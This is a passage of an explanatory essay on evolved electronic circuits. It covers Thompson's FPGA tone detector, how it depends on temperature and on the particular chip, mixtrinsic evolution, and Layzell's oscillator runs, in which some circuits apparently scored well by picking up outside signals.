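Thompson and Layzell found similar behaviour in part A of the final circuit. While the input is high, its loops are broken. When the input goes low, the loops are complete and part A starts to oscillate in one of two ways, depending on the length of the pulse that just ended. Parts B and C use the difference between these two oscillations during the first 100 nanoseconds to set the output high or low. The loop in part C then usually keeps the output steady while the rest of the circuit continues to oscillate.

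A simulation reproduced the work of parts B and C, provided the difference in part A was supplied by hand. The delays on the connections from A to the other two parts were crucial.

This also explained the grey cells, which all lay on or next to the paths of these signals. When Thompson and Layzell altered the delays in their simulation, the results resembled those of interfering with the grey cells on the chip. The grey cells apparently fine-tuned the delays rather than acting as the timer, a more modest role than popular accounts suggest. The analysis did not establish exactly how a grey cell changes a neighbouring signal's delay.

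### The part that is still a guess

It was still unclear how part A could start differently after a short pulse and a long one if nothing had happened inside it during the pulse. Thompson and Layzell ruled out beating between signals of slightly different frequencies, which had occurred in the group's earlier simulated oscillator, because no signals were oscillating during the pulse. They also ruled out metastability, in which a component hovers between 0 and 1 for an unusually long time, and slow temperature changes caused by the chip heating itself.

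The researchers' best guess was that some unknown stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse. The voltages that represent 0s and 1s would stay the same, but a small electrical difference would build up and affect how the loops started when the input went low.

A capacitance charging through a resistance reaches a fraction 1 − e<sup>−t/τ</sup> of its full charge after time t, where the time constant τ sets the speed. If τ were 100 microseconds, the capacitance would be about 39 per cent charged after the short pulse and 99 per cent after the long one. Even a much smaller difference might be enough to tell the pulses apart, because the oscillating loops could amplify it.

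For this guess to be right, the capacitance would have to charge thousands of times more slowly than those that carry ordinary signals, which cross the chip's cells in nanoseconds. It would also have to recover quickly, because the circuit could measure a new pulse after only 200 nanoseconds of low input, and the effect of the previous pulse must have largely disappeared by then. Thompson and Layzell had already tried various stray capacitances in their simulation, so the one responsible was probably in a place where they had not included one.

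Nobody appears to have published a confirmed explanation since. *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers* (Garvie, Flascher and colleagues, 2020) reported a method for analysing evolved circuits that gave some insight into how the team's own circuits worked. Thompson was part of that team, but those circuits controlled a robot and ran on a different kind of chip. A year later, Whitley and colleagues still described the tone circuit only in general terms, as one that exploited the physical properties of its FPGA. That FPGA is long out of production, so the measurements would be hard to repeat.

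The Sussex group's 1995 forecast holds up fairly well against these findings. It listed both time delays and parasitic capacitance among the effects an evolved circuit might use. Delays proved essential, and capacitance is the leading candidate for the timer's mechanism. But nothing in the forecast suggested a circuit that stops all activity to measure time. In 1997, with the finished design in front of him, Thompson guessed that delayed signals interfered with each other, which was also wrong about the timer. A complete wiring diagram was not enough to reveal the mechanism, but that doesn't show it was beyond understanding, since two researchers with more time or better instruments might have found it.

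Thompson and Layzell could still answer one of engineers' most important questions, which was whether the circuit would keep working over long periods. Some circuits with feedback work normally for a long time before their behaviour suddenly changes, and the five-second fitness tests would not have detected this. In the tone circuit, however, every high stretch of the input resets the gates in parts A and B to the same fixed values, about a thousand times a second for the slow tone and ten thousand for the fast one. A hidden fault therefore has little chance to build up in the loops over hours or days. The reset does not protect against changes in the silicon itself, such as ageing or a change in temperature.

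## Whether evolved circuits work on other chips and at other temperatures

The tone circuit measured time by some physical effect in one corner of one chip. Such effects change with temperature and differ from one piece of silicon to the next, so the circuit might not work elsewhere or at other temperatures. The Sussex group had already seen its simulated oscillator do no better than a random circuit once the gates had new delays.

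### A light bulb and an open window

While the circuit was evolving, the temperature of the chip's case stayed within about 5 °C of 31.2 °C. Thompson then tested the finished circuit outside that range. He heated the chip to 43.0 °C by placing a 60-watt light bulb near it, and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening.

The hot circuit sometimes failed on the 10 kHz tone, when its output should have stayed at 5 volts but dropped to 0 for a small fraction of the time. The cold circuit sometimes failed on the 1 kHz tone, when its output should have stayed at 0 volts but sometimes pulsed up to 5. Both outputs were still right most of the time.

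These faults were small, but the circuit's frequency limits drifted a lot with temperature. A rise of 12 degrees more than doubled the frequency needed for a steady high output, from about 4.5 kHz to above 10.4 kHz. Cooling the chip by about 8 degrees lowered the limit for a steady low output from 1.6 kHz to below 1.04 kHz. The faults stayed small because the two tones were far apart in frequency. The same drift would have caused much worse faults if the tones had been closer together.

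The drift did not surprise Thompson, because resistance, capacitance and switching delays all vary with temperature. Conventional digital circuits usually behave the same at every temperature until they approach their limits, and then fail abruptly. The tone circuit worked perfectly over the 10-degree range it was exposed to during evolution, and Thompson wrote that "no more could reasonably be expected of it".

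### Moving the circuit

Chips of the same model differ slightly in their delays and capacitances, and Thompson suspected that the configuration might fail on another XC6216. In 1996 he tried a milder test on the same chip, loading all 50 members of the final population, one after another, into a different block of 10 by 10 cells.

In the new position, the circuit that had been best in the old one lost about 7 per cent of its fitness. A circuit that could no longer tell the tones apart would have lost all of it. Another circuit in the population came within 0.1 per cent of perfect fitness in the new position.

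Thompson let evolution continue at the new position, and after 100 generations performance was perfect again. A hundred generations take about seven hours of test tones, compared with two weeks for the original search. When he moved the new population back to the old position, its best circuit performed worse, but another circuit in the population worked perfectly.

The population therefore tolerated the move better than its best member did. Layzell later studied a similar effect, which he called populational fault tolerance. Gordon and Bentley explain in *On Evolvable Hardware* that when a fault disables the best circuit, another member of the population may still work. Layzell found that descendants of an earlier, quite different design can survive in a population and replace the failed circuit. The tone circuit's replacement may have descended from such a design, or it may have been a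 near copy whose small differences happened to suit the new cells.

By 1999 Thompson and Layzell had loaded the circuit onto a second XC6216 chip. They reported that it performed worse there but did not say by how much.

A move that lowered the real circuit's performance by 7 per cent ruined the simulated oscillator. One likely reason is that a gate in the simulation could become five times slower, while real parts vary less. When Whitley and colleagues loaded their hand-made ring onto four Lattice iCE40 chips at room temperature, the fastest chip was less than 6 per cent faster than the slowest. Individual cells may differ by more than this, because a ring adds up the delays of all its cells, which evens out their differences.

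### Stronger versions of the story

Damn Interesting wrote that the circuit did not work reliably on other chips of the same type, which fits the 1999 report. Some technical papers make stronger claims. Gordon and Bentley call the design "not portable", even to another area of the same chip. Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen (2000), in *Mixtrinsic Evolution*, wrote that a circuit evolved in one corner of an FPGA "did not reproduce the same behavior" elsewhere on it. This is strictly true, since performance fell by 7 per cent, but a reader would not guess that the loss was so small or that a close relative of the circuit did the task almost perfectly.

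Whitley and colleagues wrote that evolved circuits had come to depend on temperature, humidity and proximity to FM radio stations to work. Thompson's 1996 tests of the tone circuit did not cover humidity or radio. The remark about radio stations may come partly from the other Sussex experiment, in which an evolved circuit needed nearby equipment to work.

The circuit was perfect over a range of 10 degrees and mostly right at temperatures nearly 20 degrees apart, so such statements are wrong to suggest, together, that it worked at only one temperature. They also suggest that it worked on only one chip, which exaggerates a real problem. For a manufacturer, a circuit that gets worse by an unpredictable amount on every new chip is hardly more useful than one that stops working.

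### Scoring each candidate on several chips

In 1996 Thompson proposed a remedy that built on the group's earlier advice to vary the test conditions. He planned to use about ten chips from separate manufacturing batches, so that they would differ as much as possible. Peltier devices, which pump heat when a current flows through them, would hold the chips at different temperatures, and the chips would also run at different supply voltages. The computer would load each candidate circuit onto all the chips and score it on how well it worked across them. The chips could run at the same time, so the search would take no longer than before.

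Thompson warned that success was not certain, because no test could include every combination of conditions. But he thought the experimenter could make general solutions easier for the search to find than specialised ones.

Thompson (1998), in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*, carried out the plan with five chips in an apparatus he called the Evolvatron. According to Gordon and Bentley, he first listed the conditions that affected the tone circuit: temperature, power supply, manufacturing variations, the chip's packaging, its electronic surroundings, the load on its output and the circuit's position on the chip. The list gives some support to the stronger retellings, because it shows the circuit was sensitive to much more than the 1996 tests had covered.

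Thompson held the five chips at the limits of the conditions he wanted the circuit to tolerate, and continued evolution from the final population of the tone experiment. Gordon and Bentley report that "a level of robustness" evolved in four of five cases. This result is encouraging but modest, because a manufacturer would want the design to work on thousands of chips that had played no part in the tests.

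Testing candidates under varied conditions does not always produce a general solution. Gordon and Bentley contrast Thompson's result with an attempt by Julian Miller and Peter Thomson to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers. The researchers scored candidates on only some of the 64 possible pairs of numbers, and the evolved circuits did not work for the rest, even when the search used a new random selection of pairs in every generation. A circuit can multiply 3 by 5 correctly without being any closer to multiplying 6 by 7. By contrast, a circuit that works on four different chips probably no longer relies on the peculiarities of any one of them, so it is more likely to work on a fifth.

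### What the robust circuit used

In *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000), Thompson and Layzell again tested candidates under a range of conditions, but they also supplied a 6 MHz signal from an oscillator, which the circuit could use or ignore. According to Gordon and Bentley, the evolved circuit used it.

A separate oscillator gives the circuit a signal against which to measure the length of a tone's high part. If the task was to separate the same two tones, the high part lasted 3,000 ticks of that signal for the slow tone and 300 for the fast one. This time reference also does not have to change when the chip warms up.

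Thompson and Layzell then simulated the new circuit with ordinary digital software, and the simulation behaved exactly like the real circuit. The first tone circuit had never worked in simulation. The new one therefore stayed within the digital design abstraction, although no rule required it to. Designs that keep to this abstraction will work on any chip that meets its specification. The search found a circuit of this general kind because circuits that broke the abstraction scored badly on some of the chips.

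The robust circuit needed an outside signal and did not use the unexplained analogue timing of the first one. The varied tests therefore removed much of the unusual physical behaviour that the first experiment was designed to allow.

The evolved circuit was still somewhat unusual, as the simulation showed many transient signals, brief changes that a conventional designer would try to keep from interfering. Thompson suggested that evolution can find circuits that are robust because they are digital but are unlike the digital circuits people normally design, though one evolved circuit is weak evidence for such a general claim.

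The two experiments show that changing the tests made the kind of strategy easier to foresee, but that identifying the particular strategy still required analysis. Someone who knew only that the second search would use several chips at different temperatures and that a steady outside signal was available could reasonably have predicted that the circuit would use that signal. The transient signals would have been much harder to predict.

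### Ruling out fragile circuits in advance

Researchers can also get portable circuits by restricting what the search may build. Gordon and Bentley describe early work at Japan's Electrotechnical Laboratory on a programmable chip, the GAL16V8, which wore out after about 10,000 rewrites. Thompson's search, with up to 250,000 tests, would have worn out at least two dozen of them. The Japanese team evolved its circuits in a logic simulator instead, and banned feedback loops. Without feedback, the final output does not depend on the exact delays of the gates, so a circuit that worked in the simulator would also work on any chip of that model under standard conditions. These restrictions also meant that the search could never find a circuit that used feedback or stray physics.

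If a single circuit can't cover the full range of conditions, engineers can evolve several. Tech Briefs described an AND gate that had evolved for 27 °C and gave a false response that grew as the temperature rose to 180 °C. The researchers then evolved a new gate for 180 °C. A device that had to work over a very wide temperature range could hold several circuits, each evolved for part of that range. It would have to measure its own temperature and switch circuits in time.

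### Mixing simulation and hardware

Stoica and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory found that circuits evolved in simulation might fail on a real chip, and that circuits evolved on a real chip might fail in simulation. They called this the portability problem, and used the same term for circuits that behaved differently from one chip to another.

As a test, they evolved an AND gate for a chip whose cells were made of transistors joined by switches. They made about 20 runs in simulation and 20 on the chip, each with 30 candidates and lasting 30 generations. The highest-scoring circuit from simulation did not work properly on the chip, although another good one did. A successful circuit from the chip failed in simulation.

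Some of the causes came from the simulator, which used simplified models and lacked details of how the manufacturer had made the chip. Others came from the tests, where one candidate could leave electric charge on the chip that affected the next. Some circuits that looked good during a rapid series of tests did worse when tested alone. The results of a search can depend on the order and pace of the tests as easily as on the temperature.

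The team's solution was mixtrinsic evolution, which combines intrinsic and extrinsic evolution in a single search. It comes in two forms:

- In the combined form, every candidate goes through both a real and a simulated test, and its fitness is the average of the two scores. A circuit that works perfectly on the chip and not at all in simulation gets half marks, so one that scores 60 per cent in both tests beats it.
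- In the complementary form, each candidate goes through only one test, and chance decides which. A circuit that works only on the chip may be lucky for a generation or two. With even odds, it has about one chance in a thousand of avoiding the simulator for ten generations in a row.

The researchers ran each form five times. In every run, the six best circuits of the last generation behaved similarly on the chip and in simulation. But an AND gate is a very simple circuit and five runs are few, which the researchers partly acknowledged by calling the result "only empirical evidence".

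They also criticised Thompson's use of many chips, arguing that success on the tested chips does not guarantee success on another, and that testing each candidate across a full range of conditions would be practical only for simple circuits. Their most serious objection was that an engineer who can't simulate a circuit can't study how it will behave outside the tested conditions. Mixtrinsic evolution keeps only circuits whose behaviour the simulator can reproduce.

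The objection applies well to the first tone circuit but not to the robust one of 2000, which ordinary software simulated accurately even though the search had used only real chips. A circuit produced by mixtrinsic evolution may agree with the simulator at one temperature on one chip but still malfunction at another temperature if the simulator models the effect of heat badly.

The method also selects against the unmodelled physical effects that Thompson had hoped to exploit. His first tone circuit would have lost half its marks under the combined form, because it never worked in simulation. Stoica and colleagues recognised that someone might want the opposite, and described a "mismatching" version that rewards circuits for working on the chip and failing in simulation, for example by dividing the real score by the simulated one. This lets experimenters search for circuits that use something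 missing from their model, without specifying what it is. In preliminary experiments, the mismatching version produced circuits that gave the right output on the chip but not in the simulator.

Even so, Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues later wrote in *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation* that few researchers were dealing with such practical matters. They complained that the field had concentrated on getting circuits to do their task and had paid too little attention to whether they could be manufactured. They wrote that nobody had previously made a silicon chip from a circuit whose layout of connections had been evolved, and they presented one.

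### Trying again on a newer chip

Evolved circuits from another laboratory showed the same sensitivity as Thompson's. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) reported FPGA oscillators that came close to their target frequencies, but their frequencies changed with the temperature and the piece of silicon.

More than twenty years later, Whitley and colleagues found a more extreme case on the iCE40. They loaded their best evolved pulse circuit onto three other chips of the same model. It produced no measurable output on two of them and ran at 30 ± 5 kHz on the third. The team described the circuit as a reproduction of Thompson's "millisecond oscillator", which implies a target of about 1 kHz, so on the third chip it ran roughly thirty times too fast.

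Temperature also had a strong effect. When the researchers heated the original chip to about 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude and then the output fell to 0 volts. When they refrigerated the chip to about 7 °C, it gave no output for several minutes, until it had warmed nearly to its usual temperature. Normal behaviour returned in both cases, so the heat and cold had not damaged anything.

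These results come closer to the popular story than Thompson's do, but the two experiments differ in several ways. Thompson's 7 per cent was for a move within one chip, and his temperatures covered about 20 degrees, compared with 55 for Whitley's team. The pulse circuit had evolved for only 100 generations and was unsteady even on its own chip. The team also reported testing only the best circuit on the other chips. In Thompson's experiment, another member of the population did best after the move, and a little further evolution restored the rest of the lost performance. Nobody knows whether the pulse circuit would have recovered in the same way.

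Such differences between chips also slow down research. With ten identical chips, an experimenter could divide a population among them and finish in about a tenth of the time. But if the same circuit scores well on one chip and zero on the next, scores from different chips aren't comparable. Whitley and colleagues could not divide the work this way, and loading each candidate took about 3.5 seconds. Thompson's many-chip method makes the comparison fair by testing every candidate on every chip, but this doesn't save any time.

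In 2021 Whitley's team was also trying to evolve the tone detector again. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reported a tone detector that had evolved on an iCE40. The paper showed how to map Thompson's XC6200 design space onto the newer chip, and described a system that could load new configurations more than 130 times as fast as earlier systems.

Thompson's success came from one run on one unusual chip, so it could have been a fluke that depended on a rare accident of the silicon. A second success, on a chip made decades later by another manufacturer, makes that less likely. The second circuit may well lack the mechanism that the first used to measure time. This kind of search seems able to solve the task on more than one sort of hardware, even if each solution depends on the hardware on which it evolved.

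Faster loading should also make it quicker to test for robustness, though the available tools do not yet encourage this. *BitstreamEvolution*, an open-source program for evolving iCE40 circuits that lists Whitley as its contact, has three fitness functions. One counts pulses, another measures how much the output voltage varies, and the third combines the two. None compares a circuit's behaviour on several chips or at several temperatures, so an experimenter who wants a portable circuit has to add those tests.

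## The oscillator experiment that produced a radio receiver

A circuit tested on several chips and at several temperatures can still depend on other conditions in the laboratory. Paul Layzell, who helped Thompson analyse the tone circuit, encountered this problem when trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regularly repeating signal. Half of his runs succeeded, but some circuits that scored well did not generate a steady signal and apparently amplified signals from computers in the room instead. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), Bird and Layzell called the result an evolved radio and argued that a simulation could not, in practice, have produced anything like it.

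### A board of transistors and switches

The experiment used a circuit board that Layzell built as an alternative to FPGAs. In *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* (1998), he complained that researchers who use FPGAs cannot choose the basic components and can reach only a small part of the circuit with test equipment. His board takes up to six plug-in boards, which can carry transistors, amplifiers or more complex chips. About 1,500 electronic switches connect the pins of these components through a triangular grid of 48 by 48 wires. A computer can set all the switches in less than a thousandth of a second.

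Layzell put the number of possible circuits at about 10<sup>420</sup>. Most are useless because closing many switches at once connects nearly every wire to every other.

The switches are semiconductor devices. A closed switch acts as a resistor of about 50 ohms, with a little capacitance and inductance, so it can affect what the circuit does. In an early test, Layzell gave the algorithm a poor single-transistor NOT gate to improve. After about 470 generations the gate's score had tripled, although the transistor was still wired in essentially the same way. The main change was that many switches now connected it to the 0-volt line in parallel, which lowered the resistance of that connection.

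For the oscillator, Layzell plugged in ten bipolar transistors, which usually act as amplifiers or switches. The circuit had to produce a 25 kHz signal without any capacitors. In a conventional oscillator, a capacitor discharging through a resistor sets the timing, and lower frequencies need a larger capacitor or resistor. Large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so manufacturers usually add them outside it, at some expense. Stray properties had taken over the timing in the tone detector, and Layzell hoped they would do so again.

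Loops of digital gates oscillate readily, but transistors oscillate only when the voltages and currents around them have suitable values, which almost never happens when they are connected at random. Layzell first rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillations, but this gave the search nothing to start from. He then rewarded the amplitude of any output signal, even noise.

Amplifying noise was a sensible first step towards an oscillator, which is essentially an amplifier that feeds part of its output back to its input. It was also a step towards a radio receiver, which amplifies a signal from outside.

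### How the circuits were scored

A rectifier measured the output's amplitude, and a frequency-to-voltage converter measured its frequency. The converter's output ranged from 0 to 6 volts, and Layzell set it so that 25 kHz gave 3 volts. After loading a circuit, the computer waited 5 milliseconds for the instruments to settle. It then took 20 readings, one every 100 microseconds, so the test itself lasted 2 milliseconds.

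If the gap between the measured and target frequencies counts equally in either direction, the formula is:

fitness = a + k × (f<sub>min</sub> / f<sub>max</sub>) × (f<sub>target</sub> − | f<sub>target</sub> − f |), if f is above 60 Hz

fitness = a, if f is 60 Hz or below

The terms are as follows:

- a is the average amplitude of the output. It counts whatever the frequency is.
- f is the average frequency over the 20 readings, and f<sub>target</sub> is 25 kHz. The last bracket is largest when the two are equal and falls to zero at 0 and 50 kHz.
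- f<sub>min</sub> and f<sub>max</sub> are the lowest and highest of the 20 frequency readings. Their ratio is 1 for a perfectly steady frequency and less for one that varies.
- k is the converter's constant, the number of volts per hertz. At 3 volts for 25,000 Hz it is 0.00012, so the whole frequency term can add at most 3.

The 60 Hz limit was meant to exclude mains hum, which is 50 Hz in Britain and easily gets into sensitive circuits. The experimenters had therefore foreseen that a circuit might score by passing on an outside signal, and had blocked the most obvious source.

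The experimenters had also guarded against aliasing, in which an instrument samples a fast signal too rarely and records it as a slower one. The computer took a reading every 100 microseconds, and a 25 kHz signal goes through two and a half cycles in that time, so sampling the signal directly would have made 25 kHz indistinguishable from 5 kHz. The converter avoided this by measuring the frequency before the computer took its readings. The FPGA circuits in *Evolving oscillators in silico* had met their fitness goal through aliasing, because a harmonic (a multiple of the target frequency) was recorded as the target itself.

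### Why a received signal can score as well as a real oscillation

Suppose a circuit generates a steady 25 kHz signal with an amplitude of 30 millivolts. It completes 50 cycles during the test, and every frequency reading is 25 kHz. If the amplitude is measured in volts, the circuit scores 0.03 + 3 = 3.03.

Suppose another circuit generates no signal of its own, but picks up a 25 kHz signal from a nearby computer and amplifies it to 30 millivolts. As long as the signal stays steady for 2 milliseconds, the readings and score are the same as before, because the formula depends only on the output voltage and not on where the signal came from.

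The received signal doesn't have to be perfectly steady. If it drifts between 24 and 26 kHz and averages 25 kHz, the ratio of its lowest to highest frequency is about 0.92 and the circuit scores 2.80. A circuit that passed on 30 millivolts of mains hum would score only 0.03.

The short test let the search run quickly. Loading a circuit, letting it settle and measuring it took less than 8 milliseconds, whereas each candidate in Thompson's experiment was tested with five seconds of tones. A longer test would probably have caught signals that drifted after the first few milliseconds, but it would have slowed the search.

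### Ten working oscillators

Ten of Layzell's 20 runs produced circuits that oscillated within 1 per cent of 25 kHz at an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Bird and Layzell described these as the first oscillators evolved on real hardware to reach their target frequencies. That is true only if we exclude the earlier FPGA oscillators, which came close to their targets through aliasing.

The successful circuits were hard to understand too. Measurements on a typical one showed that it did not work by beating between slightly different frequencies, as the group's simulated oscillator did. When the researchers replaced the transistors with others of the same type, the frequency changed by as much as 30 per cent, more than the 1 per cent they had allowed. They also simulated the circuits with all the stray capacitance they expected to find, but the simulated versions did not oscillate.

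They suspected that the switches played an important role. Layzell had designed the board so that an analyst could measure any point in the circuit, but the switches were packed into chips, 128 to a chip, so instruments could reach their connections but could not measure inside them.

Some other circuits, the supposed radios, had also reached high fitness, but an oscilloscope showed that their outputs were only about 10 to 50 millivolts and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. Bird and Layzell did not report how many such circuits there were, or whether they came from the ten runs that failed.

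### Was it really a radio?

A circuit needs an aerial to pick up a radio signal. A short aerial supplies hardly any current, so the circuit's input must also draw very little, which means it needs a high input impedance. Bird and Layzell concluded that the copper tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial. An open switch connected to the tracks provided an impedance of at least 100 million ohms.

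Many of the circuits that did not oscillate also responded to people. The steady part of the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close, stayed high while the hand was there, and fell if the person was earthed. An electrometer, which detects electric charge, behaves similarly. This is good evidence that the inputs had a very high impedance and reacted to electric fields, but it does not show that computers produced the fluctuating signals.

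The paper says only that "it seems" the circuits amplified radio signals, but then states as fact that the signals came from nearby PCs. It does not mention switching the computers off, putting the board in a metal box, or comparing the circuits' output with the signals the computers gave off, any of which would have been a more direct test. If the output had disappeared whenever a particular computer was off, there would be little doubt about the source.

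The signals might also have arrived through wires. A computer was connected to the board throughout the experiment, and some of the evolved oscillators were sensitive to tiny disturbances in their power supply. In that case the circuits would not have been radio receivers, but they would still have been amplifying signals they did not generate.

Press coverage was more confident. In September 2002, Boing Boing quoted a report that "exhaustive testing" had identified a long track on the board as the antenna. The researchers' paper describes no tests that would justify that phrase, though they may well have done more than they published.

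Even if the computers were the source, the circuits were radios only in a loose sense. A 25 kHz radio wave is 12 kilometres long, so if the received signals were near that frequency, the tracks picked up the field close to a computer, much as a badly shielded audio cable picks up hum. Bird and Layzell did not claim that the circuits could tune to a station or extract a message.

Radio reception is still the most likely explanation. The signals were weak and unsteady, as expected from interference, and the circuits had exposed tracks and extremely sensitive inputs. If this explanation is right, the circuits were evaluator exploits, because they scored well without being oscillators.

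A reader commenting on Hackaday's *How To Evolve A Radio* (2018) argued that the result was not very surprising in hindsight. Because the score rewarded any signal at all, the reader wrote, the search would find an antenna long before it found a circuit that generated its own signal, and would then only refine the antenna. The first part of this argument is plausible, but half of the runs ended with working oscillators, so finding an easy source of points did not always trap the search.

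The experimenters took a precaution against mains hum, so they had foreseen that a circuit might score well by picking up an outside signal instead of generating its own. They had apparently not thought of computers as a source of that signal. They had also expected the oscillators to exploit stray properties of the hardware, and some of the same properties would have made reception possible.

### An oscilloscope and a soldering iron

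Layzell had already seen a circuit use equipment not meant to be part of it. In one of his 1998 experiments, the algorithm started with random circuits and had to produce a NOT gate from two transistors. The computer applied 50 high and 50 low inputs in random order, and a circuit scored higher when its output was high for low inputs and low for high ones.

For about 2,000 generations, no circuit reliably scored above zero. Then one began to score slightly higher, and within about 50 more generations the search had produced a nearly perfect gate. The gate had no connection to the 0-volt line, which it should have needed in order to work. Layzell found that current was reaching 0 volts through the oscilloscope he was using to watch the output. When he unplugged the oscilloscope, the gate stopped working.

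The oscilloscope has an input resistance of 10 megohms, so it should have drawn too little current to matter. But one transistor in the evolved gate ran in reverse, and this arrangement worked best with a large resistance where the oscilloscope was connected. The other transistor had no obvious function, and removing it made no apparent difference.

The gate was less fragile than the tone circuit and scored almost the same when Layzell replaced the board of transistors with other boards. It also worked when the researchers simulated it with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope. Unlike the radio circuits, it did its intended task, as long as its accidental component stayed connected.

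Some of the evolved oscillators ran normally until someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench from the mains, then stopped. The power supplies were high-quality and extensively filtered, but Bird and Layzell concluded that a tiny disturbance had still got through them.

When the researchers loaded the circuit again, it oscillated whether the soldering iron was on or off, so it did not need the iron. Unplugging the iron had apparently knocked the circuit out of its oscillating state, much as a jolt can stop a working pendulum clock.

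When the researchers restarted the circuit by setting the same switches in a different order, it failed to oscillate, although the finished connections were identical. They suggested that the original order left an electric charge somewhere, or created some other starting condition that the oscillation needed. Instructions for reproducing the circuit would therefore have to give the order in which to set the switches, as well as which ones to open and close.

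Other laboratories had similar experiences. Jason Lohn, who led an evolvable systems group at NASA's Ames Research Center, told Salon about experiments in which researchers had accidentally powered a circuit through a faulty wire. Fixing the wire often ruined many of the most promising circuits, because they had evolved with the fault present.

### Could a simulation have produced the radio?

Bird and Layzell were interested in the radio mainly as an example of how new sensors arise. They compared it with the evolution of the mammalian ear. One of the ear's bones first supported the gills of early fish, a function that gave no hint of a future role in hearing. It later propped up the jaw, and in land animals it came to transmit vibrations and eventually became part of the middle ear.

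They argued that researchers could not, in practice, simulate this kind of change. Evolution in a simulator can use only the effects that the programmer has included, and programmers include only those that seem relevant. A simulation of ten transistors would have produced a radio only if someone had already thought to include the computers' signals and the tracks that could pick them up.

In *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, a 2003 paper written partly for artists, Bird, Layzell and colleagues explained the same idea with an analogy from the theorist Peter Cariani. Most adaptive machines combine a fixed set of basic elements in new ways, as a writer combines letters into words. Cariani distinguished these from machines that can make new elements, which is like adding letters to the alphabet. Bird and colleagues placed the radio in the second group because its designers had not given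 it a sensor for radio waves.

Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device of this kind. In 1958, the British cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated electrochemical systems that could grow their own sensors. By their account, each system consisted of small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution, connected to a limited supply of current. Iron threads grew between the electrodes where the most current flowed. Because the threads conduct better than the solution, later current tended to follow them. Threads that carried no current dissolved.

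When the system's electrical output came closer to what he wanted, Pask increased the current, which allowed more growth. He did not specify what a useful thread should look like. Temperature, chemicals, vibrations and magnetic fields all affected the threads, so any of these could become an input if it helped produce the rewarded behaviour. In about half a day, he trained one system to tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone. He grew others that detected magnetism or differences in acidity.

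Pask was trying to make a device that responded to sound and left only its structure open, whereas Layzell had not asked for a sensor of any kind. The radio is therefore a better example of an unforeseen sensor. Pask's ear is a better example of a sensor in general, because it distinguished between two inputs, while the radio circuits only had to pass a signal on.

Bird and Layzell thought that three properties shared by the two devices were necessary for growing new sensors. Both devices exist in the physical world, their basic parts have no fixed function, and those parts respond to many kinds of influence. The basic parts of an FPGA lack a fixed function only under unconstrained evolution.

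The success of two devices does not prove that all three properties are necessary. The oscilloscope case also suggests a limit to the argument about simulation. Once the researchers knew that the oscilloscope mattered, they could represent it as a single resistor, and the simulated gate worked. In principle, a programmer could add a model of the computers and the board's tracks to a simulation, and a search might then find a radio. But the programmer cannot add every effect that might matter without knowing which ones to include.

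This supports Bird and Layzell's word "practically" better than it supports a claim that simulation could never produce a new sensor. Bird and colleagues were more cautious in the 2003 paper, where they wrote that researchers had not settled whether a purely computational process could create new basic elements.

### How the radio and the tone detector became one story

The radio and the tone detector are easy to confuse because both came from Sussex, both used stray physical effects, and Layzell worked on both. Bird and Layzell's paper describes Thompson's FPGA experiment shortly before the oscillators because it prompted the attempt to do without capacitors.

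| | Tone detector | Evolved radio |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter | Adrian Thompson | Paul Layzell |
| Hardware | 100 logic cells on an FPGA | Ten transistors on the evolvable motherboard |
| Task | Tell 1 kHz from 10 kHz | Generate a 25 kHz signal |
| Did the circuit do the task? | Yes | No, though half of the runs produced working oscillators |
| Physical effect | Probably stray capacitance inside the chip | Probably reception of signals from nearby computers |

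Popular accounts made the confusion more likely. Salon opened with the radio and then named FPGAs as an example of the reconfigurable devices that had made hardware evolution possible, without explaining that the radio had evolved on different hardware. A reader could reasonably conclude that the radio was an FPGA circuit. Readers commenting on Hackaday's article about the radio also brought up Thompson's experiment and the sensitivity of evolved FPGA circuits to the particular chip.

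Thompson's early guess that the disconnected grey cells might work through electromagnetic coupling may also have added to the confusion. Someone who half remembers it can easily misremember it as a claim that the chip's disconnected parts acted as an antenna.

Other mistakes appear only in accounts of the radio experiment. Hackaday credited the work to a team from Duke University, probably because a copy of the paper is on a Duke website. It also said that the search ended with radios, without mentioning the ten working oscillators. An editorial change to the 2003 paper made the researchers say "We achieved this" about the aerial and the high input impedance, as if they had added these features themselves. A published correction changed the sentence to "The circuits achieved this".

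Merging the two stories hides the fact that Thompson's tone detector did what he had asked for, by a method nobody had predicted, while Layzell's radio circuits did not do what he had asked for. At the right temperature, Thompson could have checked his detector's output for days without finding a fault, whereas an oscilloscope on the output was enough to reveal the problem with the radio circuits. An engineer who wants to avoid circuits like the radio needs a better test of the output, but such a test would not rule out a circuit like the tone detector, because its output was already correct.

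## Computing with materials whose physics is not modelled

Layzell's radio circuits arose from an attempt to evolve something else. Other researchers deliberately sought unplanned physical effects by letting search algorithms configure materials that nobody had designed as circuits. According to *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017), Miller and Downing named this approach "evolution in materio" in 2002.

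The experimenter attaches electrodes to a piece of material. Some carry the input data as voltages, one carries the output, and the rest apply control voltages, which change how the material conducts. In the simplest case, the genotype is the list of control voltages. An evolutionary algorithm varies these lists and tests each one on the material itself, so the experimenter doesn't need a model of it. Pask also grew his sensors without a model in 1958, though he adjusted the current himself.

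### A tone detector in a display

Engineers make electronic components to respond predictably. Harding and Miller (2004), in *Evolution in materio*, suggested that this predictability might make the components a poor medium for a search, and tried liquid crystal instead. They took the glass and liquid crystal out of an ordinary display and laid them on a variation of Layzell's motherboard.

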